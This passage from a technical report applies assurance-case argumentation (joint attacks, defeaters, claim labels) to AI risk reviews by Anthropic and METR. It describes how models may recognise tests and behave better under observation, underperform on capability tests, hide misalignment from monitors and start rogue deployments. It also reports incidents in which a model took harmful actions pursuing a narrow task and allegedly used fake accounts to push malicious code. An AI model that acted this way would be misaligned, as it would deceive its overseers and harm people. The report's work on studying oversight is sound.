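A language model, unlike a pedestrian detector, might behave well because it has recognised a test. METR uses the term "evaluation awareness" for an AI system's detection that somebody is evaluating it. Evaluation awareness and a tendency to behave better under observation together undercut the inference from good behaviour in tests to good behaviour in use. Neither does so alone, because the awareness doesn't matter if the model behaves the same way regardless, and the tendency doesn't affect the evidence if the model never notices the observation.

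In sabotage tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned without prompting that it was in a test in 21.7% of runs. It could have recognised the test more often, because a model can recognise a test and not mention it. When the testers asked afterwards, every model identified every sabotage transcript as a test, but the question may have suggested the answer.

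Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 behaved differently when it suspected scrutiny. Upstox reported that Anthropic found a "moderate effect", with the model generally complying better with safety expectations. Anthropic still thought that it was not missing important problems, because it had improved its tests and had evidence from the model's internal workings and from pilot use. METR was less sure, because many of the alignment tests used artificial scenarios, including traps that tempt a model to misbehave, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how the model's awareness of scrutiny affected the results. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had missed, and suspected that there might be more.

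The measure of evidence that Bloomfield and colleagues suggest for Assurance 2.0 makes it possible to estimate how much this matters. It compares how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that a model has no dangerous goals. A model without such goals passes the assessment 95% of the time. A model that has them passes 10% of the time if it does not adapt to tests, and 95% of the time if it does. Let q be the probability that a dangerous model adapts. The ratio is then:

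0.95 / [0.10 × (1 − q) + 0.95 × q]

The last column of the table assumes a 10% chance, before the assessment, that the model is dangerous.

| q | Ratio | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 3.0 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 5.8% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 9.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% |

In this example, whose numbers are invented, even a moderate q removes most of the value of a pass. The q that matters is the rate among dangerous models, which nobody can measure by counting how often harmless models mention a test. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Anthropic's later work in *Anthropic Risk Report*, where he argues that awareness undermines an assessment much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. The 10% figure is also uncertain. METR complained that Anthropic had not given even a rough idea of what kind or frequency of misbehaviour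 would be incompatible with dangerous goals.

Better results may therefore have more than one explanation. In tests that followed an incident with Claude Mythos 5, newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and the UK institute over whether this was because training had improved or because the models were aware of being evaluated. A third possibility is that training rewards good test results without changing much else. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) considers it hard to tell whether developers have simply taught their models to game the alignment benchmarks.

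A model can also mistake a real environment for a test. In the four incidents Anthropic found, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected. Behaviour that would have been acceptable inside the simulation therefore affected real systems.

### Anthropic's argument in August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an unusually explicit argument about a learned system. The report covers the company's models as of 15 July 2026. The two most capable were Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that was slightly more capable overall. The company did not intend to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

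In the part of the report on misalignment in high-stakes settings, Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation inside a model. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for the model. Misalignment may therefore exist without any visible sign. The definition excludes honest mistakes and careless work.

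Anthropic's argument considers eight pathways to catastrophe. In some, a model deliberately does poor safety research or plants flaws that help a later model. In others, it escapes the company's control or distorts decisions at other AI developers or in major governments. Anthropic first separates naturally arising misalignment that acts through these pathways from two other sources of risk. It considers the risk of harm through an unlisted pathway low because it has thought carefully about the threats (Claim 7). It also considers the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment low (Claim 8).

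It then divides the remaining risk into three kinds. Known misalignment is the kind that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment is either pervasive, which means that it would appear across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, which means that it appears in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For each kind, the risk is a product:

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm left unmitigated

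Anthropic's claims assign a rough size to most of these factors:

| Kind of misalignment | Occurrence and harm | Fraction unmitigated |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Occurs often, but expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to occur (Claim 3) | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

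Most of the other claims depend on Claim 1, which does not appear in the table. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. This is based on tests in which the models were poor at reasoning in ways that observers could not follow, at leaving relevant facts out of their written reasoning and at disguising their actions. If Claim 1 is right, severe misalignment would probably have left traces, so the absence of traces is evidence against severe misalignment.

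Claim 3 has four lines of support. Earlier Claude models did not show severe pervasive misalignment. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were easy to notice. Anthropic thinks the current models' training is somewhat unlikely to have produced such misalignment. The alignment assessment did not find any. Anthropic says each line alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but concludes that it is "very unlikely". The stronger conclusion is reasonable if the four lines can fail independently. But the first and last both assume that misalignment would have been noticed, so they depend on Claim 1.

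The argument for Claim 4 repeats much of this reasoning, but with less confidence, because misalignment that appears only in rare conditions is easier to miss. It also relies on the models' limited capability, since a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe and Anthropic does not think current models can. The main argument for Claim 5 is that a harmful project would usually take many attempts, monitoring would cover many of them, and Anthropic would notice at least one and respond.

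If these claims are taken at face value, the risk from the eight pathways is very low. Anthropic rated it "low" instead because of increased uncertainty. Axios noted that Anthropic's previous rating was "very low" and that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason for the change. In its earlier update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had described the risk as very low but higher than for previous models. Mowshowitz observes that Claim 8 would have kept the overall rating at "low" anyway, which follows because a sum of risks cannot be smaller than its largest term.

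Mowshowitz accepts the equations but doubts that they help much, since they are true by definition and nobody knows how to measure the quantities in them. Mowshowitz also mostly accepts the conclusions, but disagrees most strongly with Claim 6, because of the shared-cause problem, and with Claim 7. Ruling out eight pathways shows little about a ninth if Anthropic designed its defences with those eight in mind. The definition of the threat also leaves out a model that causes great harm incidentally while pursuing another goal.

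### The argument as a joint attack

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during the process.

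The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

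Neither Anthropic nor METR presents the argument as an attack graph, so any encoding is an interpretation. A natural one uses four statements:

- L: the risk of catastrophe from the models' misalignment is low.
- K: the models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe.
- M: the models have severe misalignment that nobody has detected.
- U: the safeguards would leave much of the resulting harm unmitigated.

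The graph contains the joint attack ({K, M, U}, L). K, M and U are doubts, not established facts, so each also attacks itself, which keeps it undecided until somebody refutes it. Let k, m and u be the arguments against K, M and U respectively. Anthropic offers all three. Jurkovic and colleagues rely mainly on k, and on the simplest reading of their review, m and u are undecided. K is then out, which is enough for L to be in, even though M and U are undecided.

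The encoding shows how METR could agree with Anthropic's conclusion while rejecting much of its argument. It also shows how much less protected the conclusion is on METR's reading. If all of Anthropic's replies are sound at first, L stays in even after two of them fail. With only k, L becomes undecided as soon as someone casts serious doubt on k, even if there is no new evidence of misalignment and the safeguards haven't changed.

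The three members also correspond to Anthropic's three factors. If each factor is either 0 or 1, their product is 1 only when all three are 1, which is the condition for the joint attack to succeed. The set also passes the subset test, at least roughly, because a model that cannot cause a catastrophe poses little risk of one, however misaligned it is. The same is true of a capable model that has no dangerous misalignment or whose safeguards would stop the harm.

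"Roughly" is necessary because M covers only undetected misalignment. Anthropic has already observed misalignment in its models, and a sufficiently capable model might cause a catastrophe through one of these known faults. A fuller graph would therefore need a second joint attack, with known misalignment in place of M. Its first member would be the claim that the known faults can cause catastrophic harm, which Claim 2 denies.

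The factors in Anthropic's argument are also matters of degree. Three factors of 10% multiply to 0.1%, so Anthropic can argue for a very low risk without showing that any factor is zero. This is accrual in reverse, since several partial reassurances add up to a strong one. A joint attack cannot represent it without a calculation outside the graph. In the graph, a member that somebody considers unlikely but cannot reject is undecided, and if all three members are undecided, L is too.

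Labelling K "out" is also firmer than METR's wording, which gave only a best guess that capabilities were too limited. The assessment applies to models that existed in July 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating research and development. That threshold belongs to a different threat from misalignment, so crossing it would not establish K. The finding does suggest that anyone who relies on k should reassess it for each new model.

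### Two earlier assessments

METR's March review of Opus 4.6 has a similar structure. Anthropic made four general claims in that earlier case:

1. Its training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals.
2. Its assessment had found no evidence of such goals.
3. The model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.
4. The model's limits made ambitious harm very difficult in the presence of the safeguards.

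The first three claims are arguments against M. METR mostly agreed with the first and agreed with the second, but was uncertain about the third. This uncertainty weakens the second claim as a reason to reject M, because a search that finds nothing is poor evidence if the model could have hidden what the researchers were looking for. METR agreed with the fourth claim and with the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible.

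METR was also dissatisfied with the evidence for limited capability. This evidence came mainly from a small survey of Anthropic's employees, which METR did not expect to catch worrying new abilities reliably. Anthropic had made few falsifiable predictions about long tasks and had not used strong methods, such as additional training, to find out how well the model could conceal its actions. METR's separate *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk from automated research.

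Part of METR's confidence came from outside Anthropic's argument. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of capability. This evidence is relevant to K because many users had reason to get as much out of the model as they could. It is not available for Model 2, which only Anthropic was to use.

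Claim 4 is also hard to encode because it combines the model's limits with the strength of the safeguards, so K and U are not fully separate. A model may be capable enough to cause harm on an unmonitored computer but not on a well-monitored one. The reviewer can separate K from U by defining K as the claim that the model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe with no safeguards in place. But K is then harder to reject, and a reviewer who agreed with Claim 4 might not agree that K is false.

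METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* separates the elements more clearly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR organised the facts under three headings: means (the harmful actions that AI agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed given the safeguards).

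METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against attempts to stop them.

Representing this conclusion takes two joint attacks, because the means differ:

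| Claim under attack | Means | Motive | Opportunity | Label of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents will not start a small rogue deployment | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Agents will not start a highly robust one | out | undecided | undecided | in |

The members are labelled "undecided" rather than "in" because METR wrote "plausibly". The table also shows why the question "is the model capable enough?" needs a specified harm, because the same facts leave the first claim open and support the second. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially in the following months, which would weaken the protection that the second claim gets from only one member.

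A company could withdraw from the exercise without public notice before approving any of its non-public information, and could redact or anonymize that information. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced some decisions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR stood by its conclusions, but readers cannot check all the evidence behind the labels.

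### One cause behind several members

A joint attack by three members seems harder to complete than an attack by one, because three things have to go wrong. That comfort depends on whether they go wrong separately. If K, M and U each have a probability of 10% and are independent, the probability that all three hold is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that there is a 5% chance of some shared cause, Z, that makes all three true. To keep the total probability of each member at 10%, each must have a probability of (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 5.3%, when Z is absent. If the members are otherwise independent, the probability that all three hold is:

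0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%

This is fifty times as high, although a reviewer who looked at the members individually would see 10% in both situations. Almost all of the risk comes from Z. The effect is smaller but still large if Z only makes each member more likely:

| Probability of each member if Z holds | Probability that all three hold |
|---|---|
| 10% (Z makes no difference) | 0.10% |
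| 50% | 0.67% |
| 80% | 2.6% |
| 100% | 5.0% |

Without any information about dependence, the three 10% estimates imply only that the joint probability lies between 0 and 10%. Bloomfield and Rushby's sum of doubts does not require independence, but it applies to a claim that fails if any one of its supports fails. For a joint attack, the corresponding upper bound is the probability of its least likely member. A reviewer who is not confident that the members are independent therefore cannot assume that the second and third replies reduce the joint probability further, and has good reason to look for one strong reply, as METR did.

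Anthropic's formula multiplies factors that include the harm given that misalignment occurs and the fraction left unmitigated. Such a product is correct even when the factors are not independent, provided each is estimated given the earlier ones. In the example with Z, the probability of K is 10%. If K holds, Z is much more likely, which raises the probability of M to 53%. If both K and M hold, the probability of U is 95%, and 0.10 × 0.53 × 0.95 is again about 5%. It would be wrong to estimate the second and third factors as if nothing had yet gone wrong.

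Mowshowitz's objection to Claim 6 is of this kind. Anthropic thinks it would be somewhat likely to mitigate the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. Mowshowitz replies that if such misalignment exists, it has already escaped detection, so mitigation is unlikely. Whatever hid the misalignment during testing may also hide its effects. Anthropic claims only "somewhat likely", which makes some allowance for this, but the objection is a good reason to estimate the probability of mitigation assuming that detection has already failed.

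Dependence can also weaken the argument from repeated attempts in Claim 5. Suppose a harmful project needs 20 attempts and monitoring has a 20% chance of catching each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of catching none is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. But if there is a 10% chance that the monitoring cannot recognise this kind of attempt, the chance of catching none is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.012, or about 11%. More attempts would do little to lower this figure, because they barely affect the 10%.

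The real incidents involved both a combination of faults and a shared cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Better security might have kept those tendencies from affecting real systems, and a model without them might have stopped despite the security failure. All four incidents that Anthropic found in its own records occurred in evaluations built by the same partner, so they are weaker evidence of four separate weaknesses than if four unconnected partners had built the evaluations.

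Perception networks can also share causes of failure. Two networks trained on the same images may miss the same unusual pedestrians, even when they run on separate computers. Multiplying their miss rates would then make the pair look much safer than it is.

### Adding the cause to the graph

The attack ({K, M, U}, L) does not represent dependence between K, M and U. It is the same whether they have three unrelated causes or one, so the reviewer has to add a shared cause as a separate node.

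The obvious candidate in Anthropic's argument is the failure of Claim 1. Let Z be the statement that the models have strong covert capabilities. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic recognises that many of its other claims would fail if Z were true, and it lists stronger covert capabilities than expected as the first limitation of its analysis. A model with such capabilities might hide misalignment from the assessment and harmful actions from the monitors. It might also perform badly on purpose in capability tests, so that people underestimate what it can do.

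Z would not by itself make the model misaligned, however. It would remove the reasons for thinking that the model is not. The correct arrows therefore run from Z to the three replies, k, m and u, and not from Z to L. If nobody has yet examined Z, it also attacks itself. With Z in the graph, the grounded labelling gives these results:

| Status of Z | k, m and u | K, M and U | L |
|---|---|---|---|
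| Refuted | in | out | in |
| Not yet examined | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Established | out | undecided | undecided |

Without Z, L had three accepted replies protecting it and would have survived the loss of any two, but once Z is added, one open question is enough to make L undecided. Establishing Z does not make L "out", because a model that could hide misalignment may not be misaligned. By contrast, a shared cause that made K, M and U true would defeat L by itself, just as a failure of the shared power supply stopped the vehicle from braking. The reviewer should enter such a cause as a single attack on L.

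The node also keeps the evidence about covert capabilities in one place in the safety case, so if a new test casts doubt on Claim 1, a reviewer does not have to remember every claim that assumed it. The node cannot show how likely Z is, so the labels are the same whether the chance is 5% or one in a million. That probability belongs in the separate calculation, where it is a lower bound on the result if the cause would make all three members true. Claiming a joint probability of 0.1% therefore requires at least 99.9% confidence that no such cause exists. Few reviewers could justify that much confidence about a learned system, especially when Anthropic lists evaluation awareness and sudden changes with scale as further ways its analysis could be wrong.

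Finally, the graph helps a developer decide what evidence to collect. Another ordinary capability test would strengthen k but leave it open to attack by Z, since the model might underperform on that test too. A second reply to K, k′, could instead use evidence that does not depend on the model showing its abilities willingly. If k′ holds, K is out and L is in, even while Z remains unexamined. Such evidence could come from weeks of public use, though users might not attempt the dangerous tasks, or from additional training that rewards the model for doing its best, though a very capable model might resist the training. These sources are less likely to fail for the same reason as an ordinary test, so they support L more than several further tests of the same kind would.

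## Labels for reviewers

A reviewer who has worked out the labels still has to report them to people who have never seen the graph, such as a regulator, a manager or the team that takes over the system next year. These readers may see only one word beside each claim, and they could take it to report any of three judgements:

- Status: the label that the claim gets in a particular graph under a particular labelling rule. A program can calculate this.
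- Adequacy: whether the graph contains the right statements and attacks, with good evidence behind them. People have to judge this.
- Safety: whether the system will cause unacceptable harm. This depends on the system and where it operates, so changing a label does not change it.

### Status, adequacy and safety

Suppose A and B are both true, so C is out. The engineers then collect images of pedestrians in night rain, run the detector on them and measure a miss rate of 5%, which is within the 7% target. The detector was just as good the week before, when C was out, but the existing test gave no good reason to rely on it in night rain. The company was right to keep the vehicle in the garage, but it would have been wrong to announce that the detector was dangerous.

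Suppose instead that the operating conditions exclude rain, so E puts B out and C is in. Nobody has noticed that the test set also has no images of low winter sun, in which the detector misses one pedestrian in four. The graph therefore contains no attack about low sun, and C stays in. The program has calculated C's status correctly from an incomplete graph, but the vehicle is dangerous.

C is only the claim that the measured miss rate holds on the road, and even a complete graph would not make it a claim about safety. If the 7% target is too lax or the brakes are faulty, the vehicle can kill someone even though C is true.

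The wording of a claim can also confuse these judgements. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that if the top claim is "the system is safe", the value "unsupported" means that the developer has more work to do. If the top claim is "the argument establishes that the system is safe", "unsupported" amounts to "false", because the claim is about the argument.

Assurance 2.0 separates status from adequacy in principle. Bloomfield and colleagues call an argument valid if every claim leads down to assumptions, evidence or accepted doubts. It is sound if people also judge that the written reason for each step is good. In practice, Clarissa/ASCE treats every step as sound unless somebody attaches a defeater to it. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer this to a box for reviewers to tick, because a defeater records the reason for the disagreement. The disadvantage is that a step three experts have checked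 looks the same as one nobody has read.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that evaluators finish by writing a separate "sentencing statement", in which they describe how they understand the system, assess the case and give their decision about deployment. This is sensible, but the evaluators still need labels they can interpret correctly when they write the statement.

### Labels from argumentation theory

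The labels in, out and undecided give a claim's status under one labelling. Argumentation theorists have also defined six justification statuses, which depend on the labels a claim receives across the complete labellings of a graph.

| Labels received | Justification status | Example |
|---|---|---|
| in | strong accept | C, when E puts B out |
| in, undecided | weak accept | C, when the operator sends the vehicle out on wet nights only after the test set covers them, so A and B exclude each other |
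| in, out, undecided | undetermined borderline | C, when one version of the operating conditions excludes rain and another permits it |
| undecided | determined borderline | C, when A is established and the reviewer has marked B as unexamined |
| out, undecided | weak reject | "The operating conditions do not mention rain", when the same two versions conflict |
| out | strong reject | C, when A and B are both established |

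No other combination can occur. Every graph has at least one complete labelling, so a claim always receives some label. If a claim is labelled in under one complete labelling and out under another, it is undecided in the grounded labelling, which is also complete.

The grounded labelling marks C as undecided in three of these examples, but the finer statuses show that each example calls for different work. If C is a weak accept, no consistent position rejects it. If C is an undetermined borderline, finding out which document is in force will settle it. If C is a determined borderline, choosing between labellings doesn't help, and somebody has to ask the operator about B.

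The names are misleading, since few readers would guess that a "determined" claim is one that nobody knows to be true or false. The statuses also depend on the reviewer marking B as unexamined. Without that mark, B has no attackers, so C becomes a strong reject even though nobody has examined B.

### Open, closed and residual

Assurance 2.0 has separate words for claims, defeaters and whole cases. Besides the values true, false and unsupported for claims, Bloomfield and colleagues use these terms for defeaters:

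- A doubt is a defeater that nobody has investigated.
- A sustained defeater is one that investigation has confirmed.
- A refuted defeater is one that investigation has shown to be false.
- An addressed defeater once applied, but the developer has since changed the case or the system.
- A residual doubt is one that reviewers have accepted as tolerable, with reasons.

A refuted defeater is "retired" and stays in the case only as commentary. A defeater that nobody has refuted or accepted is "active". The case is open while it has an active defeater or an unfinished part, and closed otherwise.

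The labels for defeaters are more informative than the values for claims. A claim under attack is unsupported whether the defeater is sustained or is only a doubt. The developer has to change the argument, and perhaps the system, if the defeater is sustained, but only has to investigate a doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and tell the reader to check the defeater's value to resolve it.

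The label "addressed" can be hard to interpret later because the objection was to an argument that no longer exists. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend adding a description of the problem and how the developer solved it. Alternatively, they suggest rewriting the argument that sustained the defeater so that it refutes the defeater in the new case. This takes more work but is better for a joint-only defeater because it shows which member the change removed.

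Residual doubts are unavoidable because no developer can resolve every possible objection. Bloomfield and Rushby assess the risk of each doubt by multiplying the likelihood of the problem by the severity of its consequences. If a risk is unacceptable, the case goes back for review. Other risks are tolerable or unavoidable. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that accepting a doubt must be a conscious decision and that the case must include it.

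A joint-only defeater can pass this check when it should fail. Suppose somebody enters A and B as two separate defeaters of C. The team that collected the images accepts A as a residual doubt because it believes the vehicle stays in on wet nights. The route planner accepts B as a residual doubt because they believe the tests covered all weather. Each decision is conscious, has a written reason and would be correct if the other defeater were false. The program counts residual doubts as false, so C becomes true and the case closes, even though A and B both hold.

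Reviewers can prevent this by accepting or refusing the whole set. To accept {A, B}, they would have to explain why it is tolerable to drive in night rain with a detector that nobody has tested in those conditions. "The vehicle rarely goes out" might be a good enough reason for a slow vehicle on a private site, but "the tests covered all weather" could not be a reason.

### The declarations in SACM

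SACM, the format for exchanging assurance cases between tools, attaches one of several declarations to each claim. OMG defines six that bear on a claim's support:

| Declaration | Meaning |
|---|---|
| asserted | The author states the claim and should support it, though the support may be incomplete |
| needsSupport | The author knows that the claim needs more evidence or argument |
| assumed | The author intentionally gives no support |
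| axiomatic | The author declares the claim true as an axiom |
| defeated | Counter-evidence defeats the claim |
| asCited | The claim cites another claim and relies on it for support |

The default label, `asserted`, covers both finished arguments and ones the author has barely started. The label `needsSupport` is useful for B if nobody has examined it. C can still be labelled `asserted`, so a manager who looks only at C will not see that B is unexamined.

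"Defeated" fits rebuttals better than undercuts. In OMG's example, evidence counts against a claim, and the author then declares the claim defeated, but A and B only undercut the inference to C. A commenter on the draft definition proposes adding "or counter argument" after "counter evidence", which would at least allow for undercuts.

SACM also lets people record judgements about adequacy as MetaClaims, which are claims about another claim or a step in the argument, such as how confident the author is in it. A reviewer could attach a MetaClaim to C that reads "the attacks on this claim cover all twelve kinds of weather on the operator's list". Others could then challenge that statement separately from C, whereas a tick beside C would give them nothing specific to challenge.

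### Defeater Cards

A longer format has room for the reasons behind a status. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for describing defeaters well, and designed the Defeater Card to meet them. The card has 24 fields, including one for notes. After some basic details, the fields follow six questions: what the defeater attacks, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the team is handling it. The suggested statuses are open, mitigated and residual.

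Gohar and colleagues filled in cards for two systems. One is the drone in which badly calibrated sensors made each other's errors worse. When glare or cloud caused its radar and camera to disagree, the drone alternated between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. In two of eight test flights, its evasive manoeuvres were late. The proposed solution is to limit where the camera can point so that it never faces too close to the sun. This limit is not available on every airframe, and the card's status is "open".

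That one word covers both drones with the limit, which at least partly answers the objection, and drones without it, for which the objection has no answer. Someone reviewing a particular drone therefore needs the limitations field more than the status.

The other card concerns a DNA circuit that is supposed to register the order in which its chemical inputs arrive. The timing drifted in the laboratory, and did so consistently when the toeholds (the short stretches where two strands first bind) were six or seven nucleotides long. The team set the toehold length to between five and seven nucleotides and standardised the input concentrations. In repeat tests, the timing stayed within 5% of the prediction, and the card's status is "mitigated".

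The new range of toehold lengths still includes those at which the timing had drifted. Perhaps the concentrations mattered more, or long toeholds cause drift only when the concentrations vary. If the second explanation is right, the two conditions form a joint-only defeater, and standardising the concentrations was enough to answer it. The card has no field for which condition the team removed. A later engineer who believed the new toehold range had solved the problem might relax the limits on concentration and bring the drift back.

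The label "Mitigated" also omits the remaining risks listed on the card, which come from temperature, chemicals that degrade, and small timing errors that could build up when circuits run in sequence. A reader who filtered a list of cards for open problems would never see these risks.

The criteria call for the version of the system in which the team found the defeater, but the version field on the card is for the defeater itself. Neither example gives a version number for the system. A reviewer may be able to work it out from the date for a drone or a DNA circuit, but for an AI model that changes every few weeks, the system version may be the first thing a reviewer needs to know.

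### Verdicts in prose

In a written verdict, a reviewer can accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. None of the one-word labels can express this. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the argument in Anthropic's February report that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. With only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It based its agreement on its own tests of the model and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research.

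METR objected that Anthropic's argument relied on a staff survey that was too small and whose questions were too coarse. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely, and had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising the survey. This last mistake is small, but a reviewer makes the same one by treating an unexamined doubt as refuted.

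A one-word label would also have left out half of METR's November verdict on Anthropic's August report. METR concluded that the risk was low but that it was "plausible" the models had crossed the early-warning threshold.

The threshold has two parts, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress in capabilities must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and it must be plausible that AI automation caused this, rather than more computing power or other inputs. These two statements jointly attack the claim "the models have not crossed the threshold", so refuting either would protect the claim. METR's "plausible" leaves the claim undecided.

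A simple verdict can leave out important information, as the published wording of Anthropic's report shows. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, with the caveat that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. "Below the threshold" may have been Anthropic's honest best estimate, but readers could not tell from it that the answer might change within weeks.

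A disadvantage of prose is that a program cannot update it. If somebody shows that METR's tests missed an important ability, a person has to reread the review and work out which conclusions depended on those tests.

### Four cases

The table compares the shorter vocabularies. In the first three cases, the claim is C. In the fourth, the claim is that a company's models pose a low risk of catastrophe. This claim fails only if the models are capable enough (K), misaligned and poorly contained, and the reviewers have rejected K because of tests on the current model. The entries assume that the reviewer marks unexamined doubts and that authors in Assurance 2.0 use exact defeaters to answer joint objections. The card's status applies to a single card that describes the whole joint-only defeater.

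| Case | Grounded label | Justification status | Assurance 2.0 | SACM | Defeater Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B established | out | strong reject | unsupported | defeated | open |
| A established, B refuted | in | strong accept | true | asserted | mitigated |
| A established, B unexamined | undecided | determined borderline | unsupported | asserted | open |
| K refuted for the current model only | in | strong accept | true | asserted | mitigated |

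When both members are established, "out", "strong reject" and "defeated" are likely to mislead, because most people will read them as "false". "Unsupported" is the most accurate word. "Open" also misleads, because it suggests that the team is still investigating when it already knows that the objection is right.

When B is refuted, the label "mitigated" suggests that somebody has reduced a danger, although the vehicle was perhaps never going to meet it. If a team wrote separate cards for A and B, the card for A would stay open because the images are still missing, and the team might spend weeks collecting images that C does not need. The label "asserted" is accurate but does not show that anyone has raised or answered an objection.

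SACM does worst when B is unexamined, because C has the same declaration as when somebody has refuted B. Assurance 2.0 and the cards correctly show a problem, but their labels are the same as when both members are established, so the developer cannot tell from them whether to collect new images or telephone the operator. The grounded label and the justification status do best, as long as the reviewer has marked the doubt.

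All five vocabularies mislead when the evidence is about to expire, because they give the same label as when the operating conditions exclude rain. Those conditions remain in force until somebody changes them, but the tests of K stop being enough as soon as the company finishes a more capable model, and no label changes that day. SACM's "asCited" could make this harder to notice, because the safety case for the new model might cite the old claim as support. METR's prose is better because it limits the verdict to the models as of a stated date.

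### A proposed label

The label below is this report's proposal and does not come from any standard. It has eight fields, and the entries for the rain example are invented.

| Field | Entry for C |
|---|---|
| Status | In |
| Semantics used | Grounded labelling |
| Attacking set | A (the test set has no images of rain at night) and B (the vehicle will drive in rain at night) |
| Member whose rejection saves the claim | B |
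| Evidence for that rejection | E (the permitted operating conditions exclude rain), and track tests in which the vehicle stopped safely when rain began |
| Version covered | Detector version 4 for the measured miss rate; issue 2 of the operating conditions for the rejection of B |
| What would reopen the question | New operating conditions that permit rain, or a record of the vehicle continuing a journey in night rain |
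| Combinations searched | Each of 12 kinds of weather, paired with the matching gap in the test set; no combinations of weather with road type or clothing |

Naming B is the main improvement over a one-word label. A route planner who sees only that C is "in" has no reason to consult the safety team before adding a service on wet nights. If the label names B, the planner can see that the claim depends on the timetable, and the engineers can see that they do not need the missing images yet.

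The label should name the semantics because, when the two versions of the operating conditions conflict, a developer could report only the preferred labelling that accepts C. The label would then be misleading even though the calculation was correct.

The version field has to record which evidence depends on which version. If the engineers retrain the detector, they will need to measure its miss rate again, but retraining does not change whether the vehicle drives in the rain, so the rejection of B still holds. If the field contained only "detector version 4", reviewers would have to reopen the question about rain for no reason.

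The same fields work when C is not in. If A and B are both established, the status is out and no member is rejected, but the developer can still see from the attacking set that rejecting either A or B would restore C. If nobody has examined B, the status is undecided and B is listed in the label as the open question. If reviewers have accepted the doubt as residual, they should write that no member has been rejected and give their reasons for tolerating the whole set. Readers can then tell whether an objection was answered or tolerated.

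A label for the claim about catastrophic risk, if it followed Jurkovic and colleagues, would name K as the rejected member and cite as evidence their best guess that the models have limited capabilities. It would cover the models of 15 July 2026 and would have to be reopened for any more capable model. A program could compare the models covered with the company's latest release and mark the evidence as unexamined if they differ. K and the claim would then become undecided without anyone having to remember the connection.

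When a claim faces several attacks, each attacking set needs an entry, but sets with the same rejected member, such as the two that include the misaligned radar, can share a label. If a set has more than one rejected member, the label should list them all.

### Burden and false precision

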